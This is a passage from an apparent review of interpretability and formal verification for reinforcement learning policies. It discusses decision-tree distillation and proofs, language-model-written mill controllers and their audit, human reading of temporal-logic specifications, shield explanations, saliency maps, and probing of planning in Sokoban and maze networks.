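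The simplified Pong tree played perfectly in 50 test games, but Z3, a general-purpose constraint solver, found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. Bastani and colleagues found a region where the tree took a clearly bad action and added a node at the top that chooses a safer one. Z3 then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Each check took about five seconds. This is the paper's best argument for trees, because a person could find the faulty rule, change only that rule and check the result, whereas a network has no single rule to change.

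The cart-pole proof is much weaker because it covers only ten steps of a 200-step task and uses simplified equations of motion. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) trained new cart-pole trees with VIPER and selected three with nearly perfect returns. All three passed a ten-step check, but none passed a 200-step check. One failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so a test of 1,000 runs would have about a one in 8,000 chance of including such a start.

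### When the network still drives

Proofs about the tree apply to the system only if the tree replaces the network, rather than just explaining it, and only as far as the model is accurate. Bastani and colleagues note that the counterexample for the simplified Pong tree was not a counterexample for the original network. A network can also have a fault that its tree lacks, in which case a proof about the tree gives false reassurance about the network.

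A decision tree that closely matches a network can still disagree with it at least once in most runs. Suppose the tree chooses the same action as the network on 99% of steps, and a run lasts 100 steps. If the disagreements are independent, the probability that a run contains no disagreements is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 99% of runs to contain no disagreements, the tree and the network would have to agree on 99.99% of steps.

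In practice, disagreements between the tree and the network probably cluster, for example in one difficult bend. More runs then have no disagreements than if they were spread evenly, but runs through that bend have many. The bend may also be where the car is most likely to crash. A proof about the tree certainly applies to the network if both choose the same action in every state the car can reach. On Racetrack, a computer can compare all 222,750 states. With continuous inputs, somebody has to verify the network itself, which the tree was supposed to make unnecessary.

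Fidelity is also a poor guide to performance. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) imitated a network that lands a simulated spacecraft. A tree agreed with the network on 78% of states but earned only 46% of its return. Logistic regression, which scores each action with a weighted sum of the inputs, agreed on 73% and earned almost twice the network's return. An engineer might well prefer to deploy the regression, but it is misleading as an explanation of the network because the network performs much worse.

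A perfect match between a network and its imitation can also be meaningless. One of the Ms. Pac-Man networks took the same action throughout its runs, so every imitation matched it trivially.

### Is a readable policy faster to verify?

Bastani and colleagues measured how far each of five Pong states could change before the policy chose a different action. This took under three seconds per state for the decision tree. For a neural network, Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

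Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, object that this comparison uses different software for trees and networks, so part of the gap may come from the software. They distilled trained networks into about 40,000 simpler policies: decision trees, linear formulas, small networks, and *oblique* trees, whose tests combine several inputs (such as "is twice the speed minus the distance above 3?"). They rewrote the policies as plain Python programs without loops to compare the different types.

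They then measured how long the computer took to choose an action and how many bytes the program filled. Decision time is a proxy for the difficulty of working through one decision, and program size is a proxy for the difficulty of reading the whole policy, two difficulties that Lipton distinguishes. Trees chose actions faster than networks, but some small networks took up fewer bytes than trees with a similar number of parameters.

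To measure verification time, Kohler and colleagues generated 500 random queries for each task. Each query tests whether any state in a random region would make the policy choose an action from a random set. They timed only small ReLU networks, which they checked with the Marabou solver, and only the queries where Marabou proved that no such state exists. Verification time fell exponentially as the networks became more readable by the two measures.

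This result is little evidence of how readable people find the policies, because both measures come from a computer. It mainly confirms that smaller ReLU networks are faster to verify, as worst-case results for network verification already suggest. The study did not time the verification of trees, so it cannot show whether they are faster to verify than networks. It also left out queries with counterexamples, which are the cases an engineer would meet when checking a faulty policy. Its random queries may not resemble real requirements, although Kohler and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows how to design a set of queries that covers every risk.

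Trees should still be easier to check, because their questions split the possible states into blocks, each with a single action, as in the corridor example. But the blocks multiply over a long run, because each one may be split again at every step. In the *VESPA* experiments on cart-pole, which has only four state variables, the verifier ran out of memory in 40 of 48 runs.

### Repairing and shrinking trees

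*VESPA* uses failed proofs to improve a tree. König and colleagues first train a tree directly on rewards, using a newer method than the one that failed in 2018. If the verifier finds a region of states that may lead to a failure, the program traces back several steps from that region and starts half of the new training runs from the earlier states. It then verifies the new tree and repeats the process. This is similar to using DSMC to guide extra training in weak regions, except that a verifier finds those regions instead of sampling.

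On cart-pole, the average number of steps proved safe rose from 64 to at least 93. No tree reached the full 200, and the average return fell from 496 to 423 out of 500. The method worked better on a task in which a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. None of the original trees was proved to reach the goal within 200 steps from every starting position, but the adapted tree was in 53 of 60 runs.

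When König and colleagues ran the same procedure without the counterexamples, it reached 85 steps on cart-pole and produced 46 fully proved trees on the car task. Much of the improvement therefore came from further training combined with repeated verification, and the counterexamples added a smaller gain.

In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, a manuscript still under revision, Ringer and Tokic (2026) try to make large trees small enough to read, starting with trees of up to 1,024 leaves. Their most successful method counts how often each node is used, removes the least-used nodes, runs the policy again, and undoes the change if the reward drops too far. It records each accepted change, so an engineer can see what it removed and what effect this had.

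This method has a serious drawback for safety-critical systems because it may prune a rarely used rule that prevents an accident, such as one that stops a car when a child runs into the road. Ringer and Tokic recognize that some rarely used nodes are essential, and they intend the reward check to protect them. However, the check relies on average reward, which does not reflect emergencies that never occur in the test runs. An engineer would need to verify the pruned tree again, or at least test it in simulated emergencies.

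### Controllers written by a language model

A policy can also be a short program, which can do arithmetic as well as test conditions. Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Models to Control Policies*, used the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to write Python controllers for a simulated steel mill. Each controller sets how much to flatten a hot slab in each pass through the rollers, how long to wait between passes and how fast to roll. The language model proposes a strategy, writes the program, receives detailed results from the simulator and revises its work.

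The best controller scored 60.9 on 81 test jobs, compared with 46.7 for a simple handwritten one. It also exceeded the force or torque limits 13 times, while the handwritten controller did so 4 times.

The programs are readable, with comments and familiar metallurgical rules, but the search produced far too many for people to review closely. Siboni and colleagues built an automated audit that combines code checks, proofs with Z3 and tests on random inputs. It takes a median of 0.05 seconds per program. For all 174 programs, it proved that the controller never rolls the steel thinner than the target, never exceeds the permitted reduction per pass and never requests a negative reduction. The audit had no requirements for force or torque, so it could not catch violations of those limits.

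The best controller also failed to finish 5 of 42 jobs outside the range used in the search. In one, it had to roll a slab down to 2 mm. When the slab was 5.400015 mm thick, the mill could remove at most 3.4 mm in one pass, so the condition for the final-pass rule was not met, by a margin of 0.000015 mm. Another rule then requested a reduction of 0.5 mm, which the simulator ignores because it is below 1 mm. The slab's thickness didn't change, so the controller repeated the request until the passes ran out.

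This behaviour broke none of the proved properties, because none of them required progress. Similarly, the corridor tree never crashes, but a car standing still with nine free cells ahead never moves again. Siboni and colleagues give a one-line requirement that would have caught the mill's stall. It says that the controller must remove at least 1 mm if at least 1 mm remains and the mill can remove it. Readable code does not guarantee that anyone will think of such a requirement. A reader could easily approve the final-pass rule, because it looks sensible and fails only by a tiny rounding margin.

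Reading the code revealed another fault. The best program contains a branch for splitting the last reduction into two cautious passes, but the branch never runs because an earlier rule always applies first. A reviewer who trusted the comment beside the branch would think the controller is more cautious than it is.

An early version of the audit tool wrongly reported violations in 22 controllers. For 63 controllers, it also gave invalid proofs that the reduction responds consistently to the slab's thickness, because it used an outdated constant in place of the real calculation. The corrected version could not prove this property for any controller, and random tests found violations in 13.

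### Does readability cost performance?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that there is often no trade-off between performance and interpretability. Kohler and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin, who showed that a small oblique tree, a decision tree that can test a weighted sum of several inputs at each step, can always solve a certain kind of maze optimally. Kohler and colleagues object that this does not show that people can read such a tree. A test on a weighted sum is harder to understand than a test on speed alone.

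Experiments support Rudin on some tasks. Kohler and colleagues found that policies for the spacecraft task could be simplified to a point without losing reward, and that a tree offered the best balance of reward and readability in Pong. Ringer and Tokic's tree scored 233 on the spacecraft task, while the network it imitated scored 149. However, that network was weak, so the result does not show that the tree would match a good one.

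On harder tasks, the loss in performance is large. Ringer and Tokic's unpruned trees scored 5,023 on half-cheetah, where the network scored 8,898, and 1,815 on a two-legged walking robot, where the network scored 3,917. None of the simple policies that Kohler and colleagues tried could solve the Atari game Seaquest, whose state they describe with 180 numbers. These policies included small networks, so that failure is not specific to trees. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that a tree extracted from a network performs poorly when no tree approximates the network well.

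Bastani and colleagues' tree for the half-cheetah task kept 96% of its network's score but needed 9,757 nodes. Several thousand nodes may be acceptable if only a machine has to check the tree, but a tree that a person has to understand must be far smaller and may lose much more performance.

Most of these comparisons use average return, so an engineer choosing between a tree and a network should compare their failure probabilities as well.

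Trees also need inputs that readers can understand. For Pong, Bastani and colleagues used seven numbers, such as the position and speed of the ball, instead of the screen image. Qian and colleagues used a neural network to turn the Ms. Pac-Man screen into 16 features. Their tree tests conditions such as whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, which a person can check without learning anything about ghosts or pellets. The equivalent for a car with cameras would be a neural network that recognizes the road and a tree that selects the car's movements. A proof about the tree would assume that the network had recognized the road correctly.

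### Can people follow the trees?

A tree with 769 nodes has 385 leaves. If it is well balanced, a person can find the action it chooses in a given state by answering about nine questions. To understand the whole policy, they would have to read 385 rules and work out how these interact over a run, so the tree is readable only in principle. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) acknowledges that even a 29-node tree for a harder version of cart-pole may be too large to interpret completely. People can still understand parts of that smaller tree. For example, they can see that the top questions divide the track into three regions and that the rules for two of these regions mirror each other.

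*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that for years researchers claimed tree policies were easier to understand but seldom tested the claim. In one of the larger tests, *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), 231 online participants predicted an agent's actions more accurately with a tree than with either of two text descriptions. But participants with little computing experience did better with one of the texts than with the tree, and participants in general preferred text. A tree may therefore suit the engineer who designs the training better than a member of the public who takes part in an approval.

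Other evidence is weaker. *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) gave people logical rules extracted from neural policies, and the people answered questions better than chance, but the paper calls the experiment minimal. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) asked 19 AI experts which of four kinds of policy was the most interpretable and told them they did not need to read the policies carefully. Their answers are opinions about how readable the policies look, and Admoni and colleagues' work on summaries suggests that what people prefer can differ from what helps them.

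Most of these experiments also test only whether people can work out a single action. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), 15 participants traced five states through each cart-pole policy. Qian and colleagues asked 50 people which action a Ms. Pac-Man tree would choose and marked their answers against the tree, so a participant could get every answer right and still be wrong about the network wherever the tree differs from it. Finding a fault takes a different skill, because a person can trace the corridor tree correctly many times without noticing that "4 or less" in its second question leads to a crash.

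## Can people understand what formal methods report?

A formal verifier checks whether a policy meets a requirement written in a formal language. A person still has to check that the requirement expresses what the engineers want, and then read the result correctly.

### Reading a specification

Engineers often write such requirements in *temporal logic*, a notation for statements about how a system behaves over time. In one version, signal temporal logic (STL), G means "at every step in this interval" and F means "at some step in this interval". Suppose a robot on a grid must reach a goal within 30 steps and never come within one cell of an opponent. In STL, this is

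G[0,30](distance to opponent > 1) ∧ F[0,30](at goal),

where ∧ means "and". If an engineer types 20 instead of 30 in the first half, the robot can run into the opponent at step 25, reach the goal at step 30 and still satisfy the formula. A verifier would accept this behaviour, so a person has to find the mistake.

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people understand formal specifications. They recruited 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant judged 30 specifications for a team playing capture the flag on a grid, against opponents that never moved. For each one, participants decided whether every plan that satisfied it would win, whether some of those plans could lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it. They saw some specifications as raw formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees.

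On average, participants answered 45% of the questions correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to answer "valid", which made them mostly right about valid specifications and mostly wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped there. In the example with the typing error, the robot's direct route to the goal is such a plan, and checking it would not reveal the fault.

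Participants preferred the English text, but neither the text nor the trees made them significantly more accurate, so unfamiliar symbols cannot be the whole problem. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were very confident in both their right and wrong answers. Among all participants, confidence was higher for correct answers, but the difference was too small to be of practical use.

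The game was new to everyone, and a correct answer earned only 67 cents. An engineer who knows the system and is responsible for its safety might do better, and Siu and colleagues do not apply their figures to real approval work. But the experiment does undermine the common claim that temporal logic is interpretable. They also reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim, and none had tested it on people.

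People seem to do better when judging a single run. Siu and colleagues reanalysed data from *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a set of studies in which students and researchers who already knew temporal logic decided whether a given run satisfied a formula. These participants were more accurate than those in the capture-the-flag experiment, but they also had more training and only two possible answers, which could explain some of the difference. Still, judging one run is plausibly easier than judging every run that a formula permits.

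### Does practice help?

In a follow-up experiment, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, had some participants draw example runs before judging whether a specification was valid. These participants had to draw three runs that satisfied the specification and won the game before calling it valid, but only one run that satisfied it and lost before calling it invalid. One group received automatic feedback on whether its runs satisfied the specification, another drew runs without feedback, and a control group drew none.

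| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant. Fifty-five people completed the experiment, but after exclusions each group had only about 14, so two groups would have had to differ by roughly 12 percentage points to reach significance. The study could therefore have missed a moderate benefit. The overall accuracy of 65% is not evidence of progress since 2023, because participants now chose between two answers instead of three.

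The runs that people drew partly explain why drawing helped so little. When a specification was invalid, people who answered incorrectly were more likely to have drawn runs that satisfied it. They had understood the formula well enough to follow it, but the robot happened to win in their examples. One participant instead imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and was trying to get caught. Looking for a losing run is a better strategy, because one that satisfies the formula proves the specification invalid, even if three others win. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could search for runs that only just satisfy the formula and show them to the reviewer.

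This was a single session, and longer teaching may work better. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) presents a tutoring program that adapts its exercises to a learner's mistakes. *Tempus fugit* (Bisping, Loch and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser game in which players can cast a spell only when a temporal formula is true. The game is meant as a first introduction to the notation, and the paper reports no measurements of what players learn.

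Another option is to use a method that doesn't require people to read the formula. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), the user only labels example runs as acceptable or not and, when able, answers questions in plain language. The program discards every candidate formula that conflicts with a label. If the candidates in the robot example include one formula with 20 steps and another with 30, the program could show a run in which the robot hits the opponent at step 25. A user who rejects that run removes the faulty formula without reading it. If every label ruled out half of the remaining candidates, 20 labels would reduce a million formulas to one. But the result can be right only if the candidates included the correct formula and the user judged each run correctly.

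### Explaining what a shield blocks

A *shield* is a component that blocks actions that are too risky and lets the network choose among the rest. A program computes the shield from an MDP and usually stores it as a table of the actions permitted in each state, which is about as hard to read as a printed table of the Racetrack policy. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty et al., 2026) replaces the table with a hierarchy of small decision trees.

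They define the risk of a state as the probability of breaking the safety requirement within h steps under the safest possible policy. The risk of an action assumes that the agent takes this action once and then acts as safely as possible:

risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · risk(s′, h − 1)

The sum covers every possible next state s′, and P(s, a, s′) is the probability of reaching it. As an invented example, suppose braking leads to a state with no risk in 95% of cases and to a state with a risk of 0.4 in the other 5%. The risk of braking is 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02. Accelerating leads to a state with a risk of 0.05 in 95% of cases and to an immediate crash in 5%, so its risk is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0975. If the user sets the limit at 0.075, the shield permits braking and blocks accelerating.

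The same limit divides the states into four categories:

- *Safe*: every action is within the limit.
- *Critical*: some actions are within the limit and others exceed it, as in the example above.
- *Dangerous*: nothing has gone wrong yet, but every action exceeds the limit. The shield then permits only the action with the lowest risk.
- *Unsafe*: the agent has already broken the requirement.

The word "safe" is easy to misread here because the calculation assumes that the agent behaves as safely as possible after the current action, but the shield may let it take another risk at the next step. Suppose that, at each of ten places, an agent takes an action with a 7.5% chance of an immediate crash and no risk afterwards if it drives safely. The shield permits each action, yet the probability of at least one crash is 1 − 0.925¹⁰, or about 54%. Risk can accumulate in this way unless the limit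 is zero.

Rieder and colleagues illustrate the explanations with an example in which an operator wants to know why the shield prevents an agent from keeping its speed. The agent is at position 3 and an obstacle is at position 7, so they are 4 metres apart.

The Level 1 tree classifies the state as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. The Level 2 tree shows that, in such states, the shield permits only braking at less than 5 metres, but also lets the agent keep its speed at a greater distance. Level 3 shows that if the agent kept its speed anyway, it would move to position 5, with 2 metres left, and would then hit the obstacle within two steps even if it braked.

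When outcomes depend on chance, Level 3 collects the most probable runs that end badly until their combined probability exceeds the limit. In one test, a robot crosses a frozen lake with holes in it and slips in 5% of its moves. The limit is 0.075, and the runs in the explanation for one blocked move have a combined probability of 0.08. The move's full risk may be higher than 0.08, because the program stops collecting runs once it has enough to exceed the limit.

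Rieder and colleagues measure how explainable a tree is by counting its nodes. The table compares the trees with the original shields for simulated highway driving and for an aircraft that must stay near the centre line while taxiing.

| Task | Entries in the shield's table | Nodes in a single tree | Nodes at Level 1 | Average nodes at Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
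| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing, first model | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Taxiing, second model | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

For the hardest task, with three lanes and variable speed, the paper's appendix gives different sizes, with just under 70 nodes at Level 1 and an average of 36 at Level 2. With either set of sizes, most of the reduction comes from replacing the table with a single tree, which has about 1/400 as many nodes as the table has entries. Splitting that tree into levels further reduces what an operator reads at one time, by a factor of roughly ten at Level 1. Individual trees can also be much larger than the average, such as one Level 2 tree with 81 nodes in the task with two lanes and variable speed.

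The trees are small partly because engineers supplied useful quantities for them to test, such as the distance left if the car accelerates. Rieder and colleagues report that one more such quantity would make the Level 1 tree for the hardest task much smaller. But a node count doesn't measure how hard each test is to understand. In the extreme case, a tree whose only test is "is accelerating safe here?" would have three nodes but wouldn't explain what makes accelerating safe.

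Rieder and colleagues included no human participants in their evaluation and leave a user study to future work. The capture-the-flag results are a reason for caution, because neither shorter formulas nor a tree format significantly improved accuracy there. However, an operator looking up which actions the shield currently permits has a much easier task than someone judging every possible run, so the explanations may help operators more than they help an approving authority.

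The Level 1 tree also gives the right category for every state in the model, so it avoids the errors of a tree that only approximates a network. But the trees explain the shield, not the network. If the shield permits both braking and maintaining speed, they don't show why the network chose one over the other.

### Which inputs settle a decision?

To explain a single decision by a network, a program can look for a set of inputs that guarantees the decision whatever values the other inputs take. Suppose a policy receives the distance d to an obstacle, the speed v and the wetness of the road w, from 0 (dry) to 1 (wet), and brakes whenever

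2v + 3w > d.

At a distance of 8, a speed of 5 and a wetness of 1, the left side is 13, so the policy brakes. On a dry road, the left side would still be 10, which is more than 8. Distance and speed are therefore enough to guarantee braking, and wetness is irrelevant. Neither is enough alone, because the policy would not brake if the car were standing still or the obstacle were 30 away.

This explanation holds only for this distance and speed. At a distance of 12 and the same speed, the policy brakes on a wet road (13 > 12) but not on a dry one (10 < 12), so wetness now matters.

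The explanation also doesn't show that the decision is good. At a distance of 14 and a speed of 5, the policy does not brake, however wet the road is. If a car at that speed needs a distance of 20 to stop on a wet road, the explanation reveals a fault, but only a reader who knows the stopping distance will notice it.

To find which inputs are enough to guarantee the decision, a simple procedure starts with all inputs fixed at their current values and frees them one at a time. After each change, a verifier checks whether any values of the freed inputs could alter the decision. If so, the procedure fixes the latest input again. For the 15 inputs of the Racetrack network, this takes 15 verifier queries, each of which can take exponential time in the worst case.

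The result contains no unnecessary inputs, but a different set might be smaller. Finding the smallest set can mean searching through combinations of inputs, and there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations for Racetrack and 2⁷⁸⁴ for an image of 28 × 28 pixels. The result can also depend on the order in which the program frees the inputs. If a policy brakes for red lights and for nearby walls, and both are present, either one is a sufficient explanation. A reader who sees only "red light" may wrongly conclude that the wall would not have made the car brake.

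*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) calls exact methods intractable and uses ViTaX, a method that needs less computation and gives a different guarantee. The user names a particularly dangerous mistake, such as reading a stop sign as a 60 km/h sign. ViTaX ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect this confusion. It then looks for the longest list of top-ranked pixels that can all change by up to ε, while the rest stay fixed, without the network scoring "60 km/h" above "stop".

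A binary search keeps the number of queries low. In an example with 16 inputs, the guarantee fails for the top 16 and the top 8 but holds for the top 4. The program then tries lengths between 4 and 8 and selects 5. An image with 784 pixels needs about ten queries instead of 784. Wang and colleagues report that their method improved fidelity by over 30% compared with existing methods in tests on handwritten characters, traffic signs and aircraft taxiing.

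In the braking example, a guarantee of this kind could cover errors in the measured distance and speed. On the wet road, with the obstacle at 8 and a speed of 5, the policy still brakes if both measurements are off by 0.5, because in the worst case 2 × 4.5 + 3 = 12 is more than 8.5. With errors of 2, it might not brake, because 2 × 3 + 3 = 9 is less than 10.

Readers could easily confuse the two guarantees because both come with a list of important inputs. In a sufficient set, the listed inputs stay fixed and the others can take any value, whereas in ViTaX the listed inputs can change slightly and the others stay fixed. The ViTaX guarantee also covers only the mistake the user named, so the network might still change its answer from "stop" to "no passing", which Wang and colleagues treat as a less dangerous error.

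### Results in plain language

A counterexample may be a run of hundreds of steps, of which only a few matter. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (Fionda, Ielo and Ricca, 2026) presents a way to pick out those few. Suppose a car must never be fast near a wall, but it is at steps 17 and 25. One kind of explanation is a minimal set of events that guarantees the violation, such as "fast and near a wall at step 17". The other is a minimal set of changes that would remove the violation, such as "not fast at step 17 and not fast at step 25". A developer who fixed only what the first explanation mentions would leave the violation at step 25.

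Someone still has to put these events into words. A fixed template produces monotonous sentences, such as "At step 17, the car was fast and near a wall", but people can check it once and then reuse it. A language model can write more fluently and adapt the text to the reader. Rieder and colleagues plan to investigate using generative AI to make their explanations understandable to non-specialists.

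Such a text could misstate a correct result. For the blocked move on the frozen lake, a language model might write that "the robot has an 8% chance of falling into a hole". This is wrong, because 0.08 covers only the runs that the program collected, and the calculation assumes that the robot moves as safely as possible afterwards. An accurate version would be "even if the robot moves as safely as possible afterwards, this move leads to a fall in at least 8% of cases". The wrong sentence is shorter and easier to read, so a test of readability alone would rate it higher. Experts who checked the text summaries of Admoni and colleagues found that such errors are a real concern.

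Translating plain-language instructions into temporal logic carries a similar risk. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) notes growing interest in using language models for this, including some work on guaranteeing correct translations. But ordinary English is often ambiguous. "When the car comes near a wall, it brakes" could mean that it brakes immediately or that it brakes at some later step. A car that waits ten steps satisfies only the second reading, and on Racetrack it may have crashed by then.

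*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes LIMP, a system that translates instructions for a robot into a temporal logic formula and constructs a plan that satisfies it. The plan is correct only relative to the formula, the objects that the system matched to the user's words, and its model of the robot's actions. The paper therefore recommends inspecting the translation and the matched objects, but inspecting the translation requires judging a formula, which people do poorly.

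Software can translate the formula back into English so that the user can compare it with the original request. But if the same language model does both translations, it may turn "brakes" into "brakes at some later step" and then back into "brakes", and the user will see no difference. Example runs are a better check in this case, because a user who sees a car brake ten steps too late can reject the run even without noticing the ambiguity in the sentence.

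Only a test with readers can show whether they understand an explanation, because a proof shows only that the explanation is true of the policy within a model. A tester could tell people that a distance of 8 and a speed of 5 guarantee braking on any road, and then ask what the policy does at a distance of 12. The correct answer is that they can't tell from the explanation. Readers who answer "it brakes" have drawn a conclusion the explanation does not support, and the word "proven" may make them more confident in it. The proof does make wrong answers easier to interpret, because it rules out an error in the explanation and leaves the wording or the reader's reasoning as the likely cause.

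## What do a network's internals and its stated reasons add?

Two policies can pass the same tests for different reasons and then behave differently in new situations. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network trained to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. In every training maze the cheese lay in the top right corner region, so a network that heads for the cheese and one that heads for the corner would both have done well. When the cheese was elsewhere, this network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

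A tester who thinks of moving the cheese can find this fault without looking inside the network. Examining the internals could help when nobody has thought of the right test. It may also show which part of the network causes a failure, or what the policy will do several steps ahead. These findings can be wrong, so they also need testing.

### What a heat map shows

A *saliency map* is a heat map showing which parts of the input most affect the network's output. One method is to blur a small region of the image, run the network again and measure how much its output scores change. Other methods calculate how sensitive the scores are to each pixel, or hide whole objects.

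*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) tested whether networks trained on the Atari game Breakout learn to aim at gaps in a wall of bricks. The player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against the wall, and a gap lets the ball through to the upper rows. Saliency maps of trained networks often highlight the area around such a gap. If the networks had learned to aim at it, the gap should stay about equally bright on the map wherever it is. But when Atrey, Clary and Jensen shifted the bricks sideways, the gap became dimmer to the left and brighter to the right. The pattern also changed when they moved the ball and paddle along with the bricks.

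The experiment measured the map, not where the ball went, so the network may still aim at some gaps. But the experiment does show that the bright spot was poor evidence of a general strategy.

Atrey and colleagues ran two more tests on Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's figure, which suggested that the network used the score as a guide. To test this, they froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes worsened the network's play to different degrees but hardly changed the brightness of the score, so a reader could not tell good play from bad by looking at the map. The second test checked whether enemies were brighter when they were closer to the player, as they seemed to be. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between brightness and distance ranged from −0.30 to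 0.12 for the five enemies, and moving the enemies had almost no effect on their brightness.

These tests covered two games and one training method. But Atrey and colleagues also found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 earlier papers, and only three came with further evidence. They recommend using the maps to form hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses by other means.

A map can also miss a cause. If a red light and a nearby wall are each enough to make a policy brake, hiding just one of them may leave the policy's scores unchanged, so a map made by hiding one object at a time may mark neither.

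Later work has focused on measurement. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) summarizes tests on image models, in which some maps were insensitive to the model's parameters and several methods ranked features little better than a random order. The tests also have weaknesses, since their results depend on choices such as what replaces a deleted pixel. For game-playing networks, *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a move towards tracking attention throughout training. It cites a 2021 analysis in which the maps of Atari-playing networks came to resemble human gaze as the networks improved. Such tracking could help developers compare training runs, but it doesn't explain any particular decision.

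### Reading and changing a plan

In *probing*, a researcher chooses a concept, records the network's *activations* (the numbers its units output for a given input), and trains a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to predict the concept from them. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the concept. A complicated probe might compute the concept on its own, so researchers usually keep the probe simple and compare it with one given only the raw input.

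In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used this method on the puzzle game Sokoban, in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The network learned from rewards, without a built-in model of the game. Each of its three layers holds 32 numbers for every square.

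For each square, a probe predicted from these 32 numbers whether a box would later leave the square and in which direction. The probe had five possible outputs (up, down, left, right and never), so it had 5 × 32 = 160 weights. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on another 1,000. The probes did far better than probes given only the board. When drawn on the board, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets, although often with a flaw such as a missing step. The routes became more accurate when the network had to wait five steps before its first move, which gave it more time to compute.

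A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Bush and colleagues tested whether it does by changing the activations. The probe's score for an answer k is the weighted sum w·g, where g is the list of 32 activations and w is the list of weights for k. Adding w to g raises this score by w·w, which is always positive, so the altered activations look more like those of a square where k is true.

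They built levels with a short and a long route, where the network normally takes the short one. They then wrote "never" into squares on the short route and added the direction of the long route at its start. An edit counted as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route.

| Edited route | Layer | Success with the probe's weights | Success with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
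| Player's path | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| Player's path | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| Player's path | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Path of a box | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Path of a box | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Path of a box | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The comparison with random weights matters because even meaningless edits often diverted the network. The results are good evidence that the decoded plan influences behaviour, especially for the player's path. The 200 levels of each type are 25 handmade levels in eight orientations, so they are less varied than they look. Edits to box paths also failed in 19% to 44% of cases, so something besides the decoded plan may help determine where the network pushes a box.

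*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of how a Sokoban network builds its plans. Some of the network's weights extend a route forwards from a box, and others extend one backwards from a target. When a route runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, which lets an alternative route replace it. An engineer who knows this could look for layouts where the erasing fails, instead of waiting for a bad move to turn up in testing.

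Mini and colleagues looked inside the maze network for a representation of its goal. About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, or channels, of 16 × 16 numbers. By inspecting these channels, the researchers found 11 that marked the position of the cheese. They then replaced the activations in those 11 channels with activations from other mazes. The network's preferred move at a key junction changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. Setting just one of the 32,768 activations to a large value often sent the network towards the matching part of the maze.

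### Inside robot models

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to the vision-language-action models that control robots. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) identifies activation patterns linked to concepts such as speed and direction, and alters them while the model runs to change a robot's behaviour without retraining.

Probes can also help locate a fault. A robot that picks up the wrong object may have failed to connect the instruction with the scene, or made the connection but failed to act on it. The two faults look alike from outside but need different repairs. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) used probes to recover this connection with over 99% accuracy, and concludes that the problem lies later, in the part of the model that produces actions. If so, more training in recognizing objects would do little good.

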